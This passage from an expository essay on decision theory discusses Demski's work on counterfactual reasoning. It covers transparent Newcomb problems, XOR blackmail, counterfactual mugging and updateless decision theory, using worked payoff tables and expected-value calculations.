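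This is difficult because most proofs should change it. For example, an agent that works out from the weight of its cart that the bridge will collapse should not cross. Demski suggests that an agent could make an exception for the proof that crossing is bad if crossing never turns out badly in reality. That would help an agent with a long record of safe crossings, but not one that has never crossed, because it has no record to weigh against the proof.

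### Two full boxes and a perfect predictor

Agreement between the two expectations also doesn't help with acts to which the agent gives zero credence, and a perfect predictor can force an agent to give an act zero credence. Demski's example in *CDT=EDT=UDT* is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $100, and the large one holds $1,000 or nothing. The predictor first runs a perfect simulation of the agent in which both boxes are full. The real agent also finds both boxes full if the simulated agent takes only the large box, but finds the large box empty if the simulated agent takes both.

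Suppose an agent sees that both boxes are full and trusts her eyes. She can infer that she will take only the large box, since otherwise it would be empty. Her credence in taking both is therefore zero, so the expected payoff conditional on taking both is undefined. The chicken rule makes matters worse by having her do whatever she is certain she won't do. She would take both boxes in the simulation without comparing any payoffs, and would then find the large box empty in reality.

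Demski considers two learning agents with different beliefs about the act they can't test. He assumes that a random device occasionally makes them experiment. Leaving those rounds aside, they get these results:

| Belief about taking both full boxes | Act in the simulation | What the real agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be a disaster | Takes the large box | Both boxes full | $1,000 |
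| It would pay very well | Takes both | Large box empty | $100 |

Each agent correctly predicts its own payoff. The richer agent sees two full boxes in every round but never takes both. The poorer agent would take both, but it sees two full boxes only in rounds where the device makes it take one. It becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full box, although its program normally takes both. Neither agent ever takes two full boxes, so neither can check its belief about what would happen if it did.

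### The termite letter

The problem called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, raises the same difficulty for ordinary evidential and causal agents. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

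- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. "XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".

Suppose the letter arrives. If she learns that she pays, she can infer that there are no termites, and if she learns that she refuses, she can infer that there are.

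E(U | pay, letter) = −$1,000

E(U | refuse, letter) = −$1,000,000

An evidential agent pays. A causal agent reasons that paying won't remove any termites, so paying would leave her $1,000 worse off no matter how likely she thinks termites are.

E(U | do(pay), letter) = −$1,000 − $1,000,000t

E(U | do(refuse), letter) = −$1,000,000t

Before the letter came, whether she would pay was unrelated to whether there were termites. The letter creates the correlation because the predictor's decision to send it depends on both. Unlike in the smoking lesion, self-knowledge therefore does not remove the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent pays even if she already knows she will. She would refuse only if her credence in paying were zero. They agree with Joyce that a theory is not much use if someone else has to find the best act first and convince the agent that she will choose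 it.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that 1% of houses have termites. The table compares 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse.

| Response to a letter | Houses with termites | Letters sent | Average loss of those who get a letter | Average loss of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 990 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 10 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Payers and non-payers have the same number of infested houses. Payers do much better than non-payers among people who get letters, but slightly worse overall. An evidential theorist can say that the first comparison is the relevant one for someone who has received a letter. Her opponents can answer that payers do better in that comparison only because payers with infested houses get no letter.

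When a letter arrives, each agent can correctly predict whether she has termites. The payer expects none, and the refuser expects them. They disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently. The payer believes that if she had refused, she would have had termites. The causal refuser believes that if she had paid, she would still have had termites and would have lost another $1,000, which means that the predictor would have been wrong. A functional decision theorist who refused believes that if she had been going to pay, the letter would not have come. As long as each agent keeps responding in her usual way, further letters could not show that any of these beliefs is wrong.

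Demski's restrictive theory might not help here. If its two expectations must agree for every act to which the agent gives some credence, then an agent who is unsure whether she will pay values the acts as an evidential agent does, so she pays. Demski lists the theory's performance on this problem as an open question.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Another approach is to choose a policy, which specifies a response to each possible observation, and to judge it with the credences the agent had before observing anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study two forms of this idea, which its inventor Wei Dai called updateless decision theory. In one of them, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

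E(U | the agent's policy is π)

calculated from its original credences. This is still a conditional expectation, and Demski and colleagues associate the theory with an evidentialist conception of decision-making. But the homeowner now compares the losses of all 1,000 people in each row, −$10,990 for a policy of paying and −$10,000 for a policy of refusing, so she refuses. With the transparent boxes, a policy of taking only the large box is worth $1,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $100.

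An updateless agent must sometimes act against her own interests as she now sees them. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses her $10, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. An updateless agent pays anyway. Schwarz's objection to FDT, that a decision theory should advise people about the situation they are actually in, applies to this payment too.

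Choosing policies also doesn't solve the problem of zero credence. An agent that is certain of its own policy can't condition on having another, so it has to calculate before it knows what the calculation will recommend. Choosing policies doesn't help in Troll Bridge either. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its only policies are to cross or to stay, and the proof gives crossing the same value as before.

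### Doubting what one sees

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski looked for a way to get updateless behaviour from an agent that still learns from its observations. If the predictor simulates the agent, an agent that sees two full boxes may be inside the simulation. It therefore needn't conclude that it will take only one box, so it no longer gives zero credence to taking both.

Suppose she gives the simulation a credence of 1/2 and cares about what the real agent receives. If she is real, taking only the large box costs her $100. If she is the simulation, taking only the large box means that the real agent finds it full and gets at least $1,000, not the $100 that she would get with the large box empty. Taking one box is therefore better by at least

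0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $900 = $400

Neal's causal argument for one-boxing relies on the same kind of doubt. Demski's earlier arguments that CDT and EDT agree exclude such doubt, because in them an agent is certain of whatever it observes.

Demski suggested that CDT and EDT both match updateless decision theory, given suitable rules for how confident an agent should be that it is a copy. He corrected this after a comment by Dai, because the theories differ in how well an agent can coordinate with its other selves. One reader gave the example of a driver on a road with two identical exits who can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 1 for leaving at the first, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for passing both, so he should obviously keep driving. But if he expects to take every exit he reaches, he infers that he is at the first. Driving on would then bring him to the second,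 where he would leave and get 0, so he takes the first exit.

The post also suggests that an agent might have more evidence about untaken acts than it seems to. It could run its own program on the image of two full boxes and find that it would take both. It could then notice that the real large box is empty in rounds where it gets this result. Demski hoped to train an agent's counterfactuals on such data, but he couldn't turn the idea into a working method. A causal theorist would accept that agents disposed to take both boxes seldom find the large one full, but deny that this shows what an agent who does find it full would lose by taking both.

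### How Demski's position changed

In a note he has since added to *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski says he no longer endorses the direction it advocates, though he stands by most of its specific observations and would be glad if someone made something similar work. He doesn't say there which difficulty changed his mind.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) divides the problems between two projects. Better counterfactuals are meant to handle Newcomb's problem, the $5 and $10 choice, Troll Bridge and Death in Damascus. The transparent boxes, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are left until there is a satisfactory form of updateless reasoning. The paper expresses many reservations about applying updateless reasoning to agents that are still working out the logical consequences of their beliefs, but considers it the best hope for these three problems.

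In the 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues pursue the updateless project by asking when an agent, unlike those in the Dutch book arguments, would not want to change how it decides. They prove that an agent that selects its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that payoffs depend only on what it does and not on how it reasons.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out its response to every possible observation in advance. The other form of the theory selects one response at a time, still using the original credences, and it can go wrong in the same way as the driver. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it knows that this is its second press and assigns probability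 r to having pressed red the first time, red is worth $5r and green is worth $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. The paper's first proof that this kind of agent would also leave itself unmodified has to assume that such cases don't arise. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.
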